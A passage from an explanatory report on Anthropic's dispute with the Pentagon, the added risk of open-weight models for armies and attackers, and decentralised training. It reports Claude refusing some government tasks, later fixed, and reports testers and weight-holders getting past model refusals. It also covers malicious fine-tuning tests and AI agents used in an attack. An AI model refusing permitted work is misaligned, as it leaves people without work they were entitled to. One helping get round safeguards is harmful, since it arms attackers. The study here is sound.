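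Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

The formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the letter covered only their use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. That same morning, Michael had emailed him new contract wording, saying, "I think we are very close here."

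OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had guarantees against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anonymous writers at Astral Codex Ten found little in the published terms beyond references to existing law. An OpenAI official said the company meant the law as it stood on the day of signing. The writers doubt a court would read the contract that way.

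### Two courts and two answers

The government had used two different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts on 9 March.

The first law lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems if an "adversary" might sabotage them. Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them in public. The government's only written justification was a four-page memo in which Michael warned of hidden "backdoors" and of Anthropic disabling Claude during a war. By the time of the ruling, the government no longer disputed that Anthropic had no way to reach a model once it was deployed. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* quotes her finding that the risk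 assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding about how Anthropic's technology works".

Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers, and she did not order it to buy Claude. Her ruling protected Anthropic from punishment but gave it no right to a contract on its own terms.

Challenges under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

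On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorised. The majority did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" but thought its motives irrelevant. The ruling lets the Pentagon bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it, but other federal agencies may still use Anthropic's products.

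The majority also pointed to tasks that Claude had refused to do for the government, although Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic later resolved those problems. Lin had described one case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the ordinary commercial version rejected some of the agency's requests and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's republished news report *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

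Her objection matters to other developers because any company that trains a model can train it to refuse certain tasks. The government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier in itself than other models whose workings nobody can fully inspect. If the ability to build in refusals is enough to justify the label, the government could apply it to almost any supplier that openly insists on limits.

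Anthropic made a related argument on 13 October when it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It warned that American companies could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no broadly important legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

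### The Pentagon's new suppliers

The Pentagon signed agreements for classified networks in May 2026 without waiting for the courts. The companies that signed included Nvidia and the start-up Reflection AI, which were brought in to provide open models.

An open model appeals to a customer that has just quarrelled with its supplier. Once the Pentagon has the weights and a licence that allows any use, the developer can't impose new conditions on that copy, though it can stop publishing newer models.

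Michael told reporters that by 10 September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work off Claude and expected to finish that month. He said the work on Maven, the Palantir software that had used Claude, had moved months earlier. Vincent also reports that Michael admitted relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute.

On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael said on CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a risk. He complained that its terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His complaint doesn't match the court record, in which Anthropic had offered to drop all but two restrictions. Michael may have had earlier terms in mind, or he may read the ban on autonomous warfare very broadly.

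### What the refusal cost the military

The Pentagon took about six and a half months to reach that 90%, and it still had a model to use in the meantime. Freedom Bunker repeats a CNBC report that the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. Hegseth had ordered Anthropic to keep providing its services during the changeover, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the move.

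The main burden was therefore probably replacing one model with several others, and defence contractors shared it. Their trade associations told Judge Lin that members had to redesign products containing Claude without clear guidance on what the rules required.

The effect on quality is much harder to judge. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster, but he had a strong interest in saying so. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. That comparison is weak evidence about the models, because GenAI.mil did not let the official build agents or connect it to an email inbox. No public test compares how well the old and new models do the same military task.

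The government's behaviour suggests that it wanted to keep access to some of Anthropic's products. In April 2026, weeks after the designation, news reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling.

The refusal probably did not prevent either of the two uses Anthropic objected to. Anthropic kept its own product out of such work under the contract, but the Pentagon can ask another supplier for a model to carry out any form of surveillance that is lawful.

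### What the refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic lost an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. It told Judge Lin that if the broadest version of the ban survived, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected to the Pentagon, and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026.

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's action. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its non-military work with the Food and Drug Administration.

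Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic still estimates its losses in the billions, though no court has confirmed this. Despite the dispute, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, about 400 times the maximum value of the agreement it had lost. A smaller company with the same principles might not have survived long enough to reach a court.

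### Why Anthropic had more power than Meta

Anthropic's position was as weak as Meta's in one respect. The Pentagon had a working copy of Claude on its networks, and Anthropic relied on the Pentagon to keep a promise.

But the Pentagon wanted more than that copy, so it needed Anthropic to sign a contract for GenAI.mil and supply newer models. To update a deployed Claude model, Anthropic has to train and deliver a replacement, which the customer tests before using. An army that loses its supplier can keep running an old model, but that model falls further behind each time a competitor releases a new one.

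Meta had little of this leverage because ChatBIT's makers did not need a newer Llama, a contract or technical help. To keep its next model from the Chinese army, Meta would have had to withhold it from everyone else too.

The two armies also treated their suppliers' terms differently. The Chinese researchers ignored Meta's licence, apparently without consequences. The Pentagon could have secretly ignored Anthropic's terms, but it spent months trying to change them, presumably because its officials and contractors expected to be bound by what they signed. A written limit can therefore influence a customer that takes its contracts seriously, even if the supplier can't monitor its use, though such a customer may also have the most power to retaliate.

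### How long a refusal lasts

An owner that refuses military use can also reverse that decision later. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, an early Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, and Google let the contract run out. It then promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed that promise from its principles in February 2025, and by May 2026 it was among the suppliers for classified networks. OpenAI dropped its own ban on military and warfare uses in January 2024.

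Neither company needed a vote of its users or staff to do this. Competition makes such changes more likely, because an owner that refuses loses the work to a competitor. Palantir took over much of Maven after Google left. Hegseth applied the same pressure in February 2026 when he told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

Anthropic kept two restrictions but agreed to give up most of the others during the negotiations. A future board or chief executive could give up those two as well, so the company's policy in 2026 is weak evidence of what armies will be able to use its models for in 2030.

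### Would a collective owner have stood differently?

Once a collective has published its model, its members can't stop the Pentagon from using it by voting. A collective that hosts its model and has never released it could have refused military use, but it would have faced different pressures than Anthropic did.

Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to decide. A company can decide that quickly because a few people have the authority. A collective with thousands of members might not manage to hold a vote in that time, so its existing rules would stand. If those rules banned autonomous weapons from the start, the slow procedure would help it keep refusing. The same slowness would also prevent the kind of bargaining that brought Anthropic and the Pentagon "very close" to a deal in March.

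Pressure on individual members could be a bigger problem. Hegseth announced that military contractors must stop all business with Anthropic. The same order against a network that trains a model together would have applied to any member with a Pentagon contract, including cloud companies. Those members would have had to choose between the network and their military work, and the network could have lost much of its computing power before it held a vote. Judge Lin found that Hegseth had no legal authority for this part of his order, but her first ruling came almost a month after he announced it.

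Members would also have to pay for the lawsuit. Anthropic had investors, other customers and a large legal team, whereas members who had joined to earn money might prefer to accept the contract.

A publicly owned laboratory outside the United States would risk less by refusing the Pentagon, since it would have little American military business to lose. Refusing its own defence ministry would be harder, because its government could change the laboratory's rules or cut its budget.

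A collective with a permanent ban on military use and enough money of its own might well have refused as firmly as Anthropic did, and for longer. But under a ban as broad as CERN's, it would never have supplied the Pentagon, so it would have had no contract in which to negotiate limits on surveillance or weapons.

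## How much capability do open weights add for armies and attackers?

Once a model is free to download, nobody can deny it to an army, a militia or a criminal. This matters only if the model lets them do something they could not have done otherwise, so any estimate of what a release adds has to start from what each of them already has.

### The marginal-risk test

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a six-step test of marginal risk. One of its examples was AI that searches software for security flaws, which helps attackers break in and defenders fix them.

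1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. A lone hacker and an intelligence agency may both look for flaws in a bank's software, but they work differently.
2. Establish the risk without open models. Attackers have long had automated tools for finding flaws, and they need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them.
3. List the existing defences. Companies put several layers of protection around their systems and pay outsiders who report flaws.
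4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attacker who had successfully used one to automate the search for flaws.
5. Work out how easily defenders could respond. They can use the same models, and they have better access to their own systems than an attacker does.
6. State the assumptions. Here the main ones were that defenders would keep better tools than attackers and that stronger models would not upset the balance between them.

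They concluded that open models added little risk of this kind in 2024. The same test gave the opposite result for fake sexual images of real people. Anyone could fine-tune an open image model on photos of a particular person and run it on a laptop. People had already been harmed this way, and good defences were hard to find.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some steps. Those six may still be right about the danger, but they can't establish by themselves that open models increase it.

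The answer at step 4 depends heavily on what the open model is compared with. A model that explains how a virus spreads adds a lot compared with having no information, but almost nothing compared with a search engine. Compared with a closed model of the same ability, it adds only what the closed model's safeguards would have stopped, and people sometimes get around those safeguards.

The test covers only harm, with no way to weigh it against the benefits of publishing, and it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of yet.

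### How far open models trail closed ones

Someone who already has a strong closed model gains little ability from a weaker open one. Researchers usually express the gap in capability between open and closed models as a lag, the number of months between the release of a closed model and the release of the open model that matches it.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, measures the lag with an index that combines many benchmarks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of the index for cyber tasks. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran their own tests and published the results in July 2026, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*.

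| Source and date | Open model | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best open models since January 2026 | Index of many benchmarks | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including some private tests | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | All fields tested | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber tasks only | About 4 months |
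| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

The choice of tests explains much of the spread. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI added tests that DeepSeek had not reported, some of them unpublished, and found that V4 Pro performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China, but it committed to its tests before it saw the results. Even DeepSeek put V4 three to six months behind the best models in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

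CAISI tests the models on the same questions and assumes that each model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ. The chance that a model gets a question right is then 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then compares the open model's ability with those of American models released at different times.

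A lag measured in months can correspond to a large difference in ability. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out in the same month, scored 1,260. That 460-point lead multiplies the odds by about 14, so if V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

The drop in AISI's figure from six to ten months in 2025 suggested that open models were catching up, but later measurements don't clearly confirm this. Barry's October figure is back at six to seven months, although he used a different method. On Epoch AI's general index, the lag rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, according to the dated summaries on its *Open-weight models* page.

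### What a lag of a few months means for an attacker

AISI measures cyber ability partly by the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. If this length doubles every 4.7 months, the best closed model can complete tasks 2^(*t*/4.7) times as long as an open model that is *t* months behind. That is about 1.8 times as long for a lag of four months and 2.8 times for seven months. If the best closed model could complete tasks that take an expert ten hours, the open model could complete tasks that take about three and a half to five and a half hours.

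The result is fairly sensitive to the doubling time. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave an earlier estimate of eight months, which would make the tasks only 1.4 to 1.8 times shorter. Lyptus Research tested models on 291 tasks and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. The Decoder reports that Lyptus also estimated the lag of open models at 5.7 months, so an open model would manage tasks half as long.

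These conversions assume steady progress, but closed models have recently improved faster. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. AISI's figure of four to seven months compares GLM-5.2 with models from before those jumps, so GLM-5.2 was further behind the newest closed models than the trend would suggest.

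ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 21.4. Given those scores, it seems premature to say that open-weight models have made the debate over restricting Mythos moot, as a Lawfare column did in the month Z.ai published GLM-5.2. Kimi K3, a later open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder.

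Open models come closer to restricted ones on less demanding work. In autumn 2026, the evaluation company Vals tested how well AI models could break into simulated company networks. A restricted OpenAI model met about 81% of the objectives and a DeepSeek model that anyone can download met 73%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. In the harder scenario, which required getting from one company's network into another's, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21. An attacker with an open model could probably do most of the routine work of a break-in but would fail more often at the hardest steps than one with a restricted model.

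### Armies that have their own suppliers

Major militaries gain the least raw capability from open weights. The Pentagon has agreements with eight companies for its classified networks, so an open model mostly gives it independence from any one of them and the freedom to alter the model. The open model would usually be several months older than the best closed one, but that may not matter much to an army that needs two years to test and install a new system, since either model would be out of date by then.

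China's army is harder to judge because most of the public evidence comes from procurement records. For *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (Baptista and Potkin, 2025), Reuters reviewed patents, tenders and research papers from the two years before October 2025. The article describes the P60, a military vehicle that the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled in February 2025. The P60 runs on DeepSeek and can carry out combat-support operations by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Communist Party officials promoted it in press statements, which are good evidence that the vehicle exists but don't establish that any unit uses it.

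Tenders are weaker evidence still, because they record what an army would like to buy. Taiwan News (2025) reports that about a dozen tenders from organisations linked to the Chinese army mentioned DeepSeek in 2025. A tender from November 2024 asked for robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives. Reuters could not find out whether anyone had supplied them, according to its report in The Jerusalem Post. China has used armed Unitree robot dogs in drills, but that doesn't mean they ran on a language model.

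Some projects have moved past the tender stage to contract awards. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* cites a procurement platform run by the Chinese army that lists several defence companies as winners. A winning company has agreed to deliver something, but it may deliver late, or soldiers may not use the product.

Three researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology later analysed thousands of public procurement requests from the previous three years. They concluded that China's army was testing AI for uncrewed combat vehicles, cyber defence, ship tracking, target acquisition and disinformation with faked videos, according to The Decoder. They described experiments on a remarkable scale, but the list covers all kinds of AI, not only open language models. The army would probably keep its most sensitive purchases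 secret, so the public record may also understate what it has.

The publication of DeepSeek's weights would explain little of the Chinese army's use of its models, even if all of these projects were in service. DeepSeek is a Chinese company, and the government could very likely have obtained its models for the army if the company had kept them closed. Analysts told Reuters that the army wants "algorithmic sovereignty", meaning less reliance on foreign technology, so it has a reason to prefer a domestic model even when a foreign one is free.

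American open-weight models probably add less to China's army now than they did when its researchers built ChatBIT on a Llama model, because the strongest open models are now Chinese. That would change if an American company released the weights of a frontier model. CAISI found that the best American models tend to be about eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones, so such a release could give the Chinese army up to eight months of progress at once. Chinese companies could also use the model to improve their own.

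### States without a leading developer

Suppose a small country wants a model for its military intelligence service, but no company there can train one. An American ally can probably buy a closed model from an American supplier, but a country under American sanctions can't.

With open weights, the same country can run a model about half a year behind the frontier on its own sealed network. Most defence ministries can get the hardware. A model with a trillion weights fills about a terabyte, and Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a standard server with eight of them has just enough memory to hold it. Serving thousands of analysts at once would take many more servers. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on rented machines with H200 and newer chips, and a foreign ministry could do the same for work that isn't secret.

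This country differs greatly from the United States or China at the second and third steps of the marginal-risk test. Its existing tools are poor, and the main defence against it is that suppliers refuse to serve it. Publishing a model's weights removes that defence. Limits on chip exports could still help, but keeping a country from getting eight chips is much harder than keeping it from getting the tens of thousands it would need to train a frontier model.

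Open weights would help with some kinds of military work more than others. A model can summarise reports, translate, write software and help plan a cyberattack straight away, but it can't make up for a shortage of aircraft or ammunition. A country also needs engineers to install the model and connect it to its own data. Open weights therefore probably add most for states that have money and engineers but few willing suppliers. A very poor state may gain little even though the model is free.

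### Armed groups and criminals

Criminals already use closed models, where they can give a false identity or make a request look innocent. With an open-weight model, they avoid the risk that a company will notice and close their account.

Open weights may also help armies and attackers avoid refusals. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused the ExploitBench tasks, which look like ordinary security research. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused AISI's cyber tasks, but AISI got past this by asking again. People who have the weights can also remove the refusals altogether, so the models could be at least as helpful to an attacker as these results show.

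Cost is hardly an obstacle. In Vals's tests, one attempt on a simulated network cost $2–3 with DeepSeek and $17–46 with OpenAI's model. AISI estimated that a long run on one of its simulated networks would cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $46 with GLM-5.2, while the older closed models it compared them with cost about $85. A group that doesn't want to rent machines has to use a smaller model, which puts it further behind the frontier. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

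Simulations make break-ins look easier than they are. AISI's simulated network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers, and taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. No staff watch for intruders, and the attacker isn't penalised for setting off an alarm. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on this network and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the technical skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan.

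In the most worrying result for defenders, reported by Epoch AI in October 2026, GLM-5.3 turned published fixes to the Firefox browser's code into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks would have needed only one click from the victim. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes fixes before users receive them in an update, and anyone who studies a fix can work out the flaw it corrects.

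In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues had no evidence of attackers using open models successfully, and they assumed that better models wouldn't much change the balance between attack and defence. The Firefox result doesn't meet their standard of evidence, because researchers, not criminals, did the work, but it does weaken their assumption. If an attacker needs only a few days to work out an exploit from a repair and users wait weeks for the update, better defensive tools won't help unless the update also arrives sooner.

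Real attacks are harder to attribute to open models. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) responds to a wave of serious flaws disclosed in October 2026, which some people called "Black October". Lambert treats it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. He also thinks that much of the work behind it is people trying to repair the internet, and that the strain on emergency teams "seems like the system working". A count of disclosed flaws can't show how much harm open models cause, because a flaw that a defender found with a closed model counts the same as one that an attacker found with an open model.

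Open weights probably help armed groups more with cyberattacks than with physical fighting, and each new release probably helps more than the last. They help groups with some technical skill the most, because skilled criminals already had good tools and people with no skill may not know what to do when the model gets stuck.

### Biological weapons and the laboratory trial

Models have outperformed experts on written biology questions for some time. But making a biological weapon also takes laboratory work, and someone with perfect instructions can still ruin that work through contamination. Kapoor and colleagues cited two 2024 studies in which language models did not significantly improve people's access to the relevant information compared with the internet. They added that information might not be the main obstacle.

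Earlier studies of actual laboratory work were short or had at most ten participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a much larger trial, which randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Over the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five laboratory tasks, most of them steps in making a virus from its genetic code. The researchers published their plan in advance, and independent judges decided who had succeeded.

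AI made no measurable difference to the main result. Four people with language models (5.2%) completed the core series of tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). People with AI did better at four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, but chance could explain even that.

The trial can't rule out a moderate effect because only nine people finished. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The low end would mean that AI made success less likely, and the high end would be a serious concern.

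The trial is also a poor guide to the models of late 2026, because its participants used models from mid-2025. If open models lag behind closed ones in biology by as much as they do on general benchmarks, people could download a model as good as those in the trial by about early 2026, when the trial came out, and the open models published since then are better. A newer model might spot a mistake in a photograph of a dish that an older one would have missed. The participants were also new to laboratory work, so the trial didn't measure how much a model would help a trained biologist.

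CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 are more recent but narrower. The model answered sensitive questions about biology more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the results indicate how readily the model helps, but its benefit to someone working in a laboratory remains uncertain.

A state with its own biological weapons programme would probably gain less from such answers than a novice would, because it already employs people who know them. It might gain more from models that speed up research, but a trial with beginners could not detect that gain.

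### Defenders and the Hugging Face case

The same comparison applies to the benefits. During the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, safeguards on closed models blocked the company's requests for help. The benefit of open weights was how much more GLM-5.2 helped than whatever else its staff could have used in time. That benefit could have been large if closed models really were unavailable to them.

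Accounts of the obstacle differ a little. Philip Rathle, technology chief of the software company Neo4j, told Cybernews that Hugging Face couldn't get access to sufficiently capable frontier models. That problem needs a different remedy from refusals by a model's safeguards. Looser safeguards for approved security teams would deal with refusals, but a company that isn't approved would still lack access.

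The episode also shows that withholding a model's weights does not always prevent attacks, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own systems.

Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, says that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI calls this overstated. He gives the example of a ransomware gang, which can change its methods in a week, while a hospital cannot. Delangue is right that defenders can share a repair very easily, but Papadatos's argument is stronger for organisations that are slow to install it. Hugging Face has skilled engineers and its own servers, which most hospitals lack.

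Restricted access can also help defenders who get it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 13 large American companies in April 2026. A later paper, summarised in a post that Mediafax reproduces, compared them with 267 Chinese technology firms that had no access. It found that the 13 companies disclosed about 120% more flaws than they otherwise would have. The gain was about 40% when they were compared with 26 large firms outside China instead. Even the smaller figure is uncertain, because Anthropic had chosen the companies and the paper counted only disclosed flaws.

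A gain of that size would be a good reason to let defenders use closed models first, in the months before open models catch up. A small firm outside the programme benefits only if it uses a product from one of the chosen companies. Otherwise it has to wait for an open model, which attackers will get on the same day.

### Worst-case tests before release

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this method malicious fine-tuning.

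Researchers trained one version of gpt-oss to be as good as possible at tasks related to creating biological threats, and let it browse the web while it worked. They trained another on capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into a practice system to find hidden text. They then gave both versions the tests OpenAI uses for its own frontier models.

The altered versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" for biological and cyber risk, the level at which it requires stronger protections. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the work and agreed that the larger gpt-oss model did not reach that level either.

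OpenAI also asked how much gpt-oss would add to what people could already download, which is close to the fourth step of Kapoor and colleagues' test. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues thought gpt-oss might slightly increase open models' ability in biology.

These tests are stricter than asking an unaltered model dangerous questions, because few criminals could match OpenAI's engineers or computers. A state might be able to, and it could also train the model on secret data that OpenAI doesn't have. The tests covered only two kinds of harm, and they can't measure the effect of better training methods or tools that people will invent later and apply to the same weights.

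A worst-case test can stop a dangerous release, but it doesn't make the model any safer.

### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Training a model to refuse leaves its knowledge in place, which is why people can undo the refusals so easily. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes an attempt to keep the knowledge out from the start. The researchers used several stages of automatic screening to filter documents about dangerous biology out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on what remained.

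The filtered models did poorly on questions chosen to stand in for dangerous biological knowledge, with no noticeable loss of other abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on text about biological threats. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). Existing methods, which developers apply after the main training, protected models against less than a tenth as much.

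This result is promising because the filtering still works when an attacker alters the weights, which defeats most safeguards on open models. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or let them search for it, so a person with the right documents could have the model explain them. These models were also far smaller than GLM-5.2, and a larger model might work out some of what the filter had removed.

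Filtering would probably be most effective against novices who don't know which documents they need, and least effective against a state laboratory with its own library. It is also much better suited to biology than to cyberattacks, because a model can write good software without information on handling pathogens, but would write unsafe programs without information on security flaws. Ordinary military work, such as summarising reports, relies on almost nothing that could be filtered out.

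## Can a scattered network train a powerful model?

Most of the open-weight models that armies and attackers can download come from a few companies, which could stop publishing them at any time. That would matter less if strangers could pool their computers over the internet and train equally good models. By late 2026 such a group had trained a respectable model with 72 billion weights, but with perhaps a thousandth of the computing power used to train a frontier model.

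### Why training normally needs tightly linked chips

In the simplest arrangement, every group of chips holds a copy of the model and reads a different batch of text. Each group calculates a gradient, a list of small adjustments (one per weight) that would improve the model's predictions for that batch. The groups then average their gradients and all make the same adjustment before reading more text, which keeps the copies identical. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that chips in a data centre update each other this way several times a second.

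According to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), training software is designed for links of hundreds of gigabits per second, which data centres provide through special networks. Machines connected over the internet get hundreds of megabits, about a thousandth as much. The software also relies on every machine to keep working. Even in a purpose-built cluster of 16,384 chips, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model. In a scattered network, volunteers can also switch their computers off whenever they like.

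Suppose a model has 72 billion weights and the adjustment to each weight takes 2 bytes. A full set of adjustments is 144 gigabytes, or 1,152 gigabits, and takes about 3.2 hours to send at 100 megabits per second. A training run can easily have 100,000 steps, so participants who sent a full set at every step would spend more than 36 years just sending adjustments.

### How sites can exchange less

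In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method that lets sites exchange their progress far less often. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, divide training into rounds:

1. Every site starts the round with the same weights.
2. Each site trains its own copy for many steps, using its own share of the text, without contacting the others.
3. Each site sends only the net change in its weights since the start of the round.
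4. The sites average these changes and use the result to update the shared weights, which everyone then uses for the next round.

In its basic form, the update rule is:

Δ_r = θ(t) − θ_r(t, H)

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − α × (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_R) / R

Here θ(t) is the list of shared weights at the start of round *t*, and *R* is the number of sites. *H* is the number of steps each site takes alone, θ_r(t, H) is site *r*'s list of weights after those steps, and Δ_r is that site's net change. The number α sets how much of the average change to apply. DiLoCo also adds momentum, which carries part of the change from earlier rounds into the current one.

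For example, if a weight starts at 10 and training moves it to 8 at one site and 9 at another, the net changes are 2 and 1. Their average is 1.5, so if α is 1, the new shared weight is 8.5.

Douillard and colleagues tested the method with eight groups of chips. The model was as good as one trained in the usual way, although the groups communicated 500 times less. For the 72-billion-weight model, exchanging every 500 steps cuts the average sending time to about 23 seconds a step. Compressing each exchange a hundredfold would cut that time to about 0.23 seconds.

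| Method | Average sending time per step | Total for 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange at every step | 3.2 hours | More than 36 years |
| Exchange every 500 steps | 23 seconds | About 27 days |
| Exchange every 500 steps, compressed 100 times | 0.23 seconds | About 6.4 hours |

These times cover sending one copy at 100 megabits per second. A site also has to receive the other sites' changes, so the total times would be longer.

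A hundredfold compression is realistic. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) describes a run in which each participant divided its changes to the model into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest from each block. Each change sent took 2 bits for a rough value and 12 bits for its position, so a block took 896 bits. At the full 32 bits per change, the block would have taken 131,072 bits, about 146 times as many. Participants saved most of what they hadn't sent and added it to the next round, so a small change that kept recurring would eventually be sent.

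Training this way lowers the model's quality somewhat, because the sites' copies drift apart while they train separately. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that going from one site to eight lowers quality as much as cutting the computing power by a factor of 1.5. If the same loss applied every time the number of sites grew eightfold, a run with 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing power as an ordinary run (1.5^(log₈ 10,000)). Nobody has tested that extrapolation. Lidin and colleagues had their participants exchange updates every 30 steps, whereas the arithmetic above assumes an exchange every 500 steps.

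### Splitting the model between home computers

With DiLoCo, every site needs enough memory for the whole model. A good gaming graphics card has 24 gigabytes, so it can't hold 144 gigabytes of weights, let alone the extra data that training requires.

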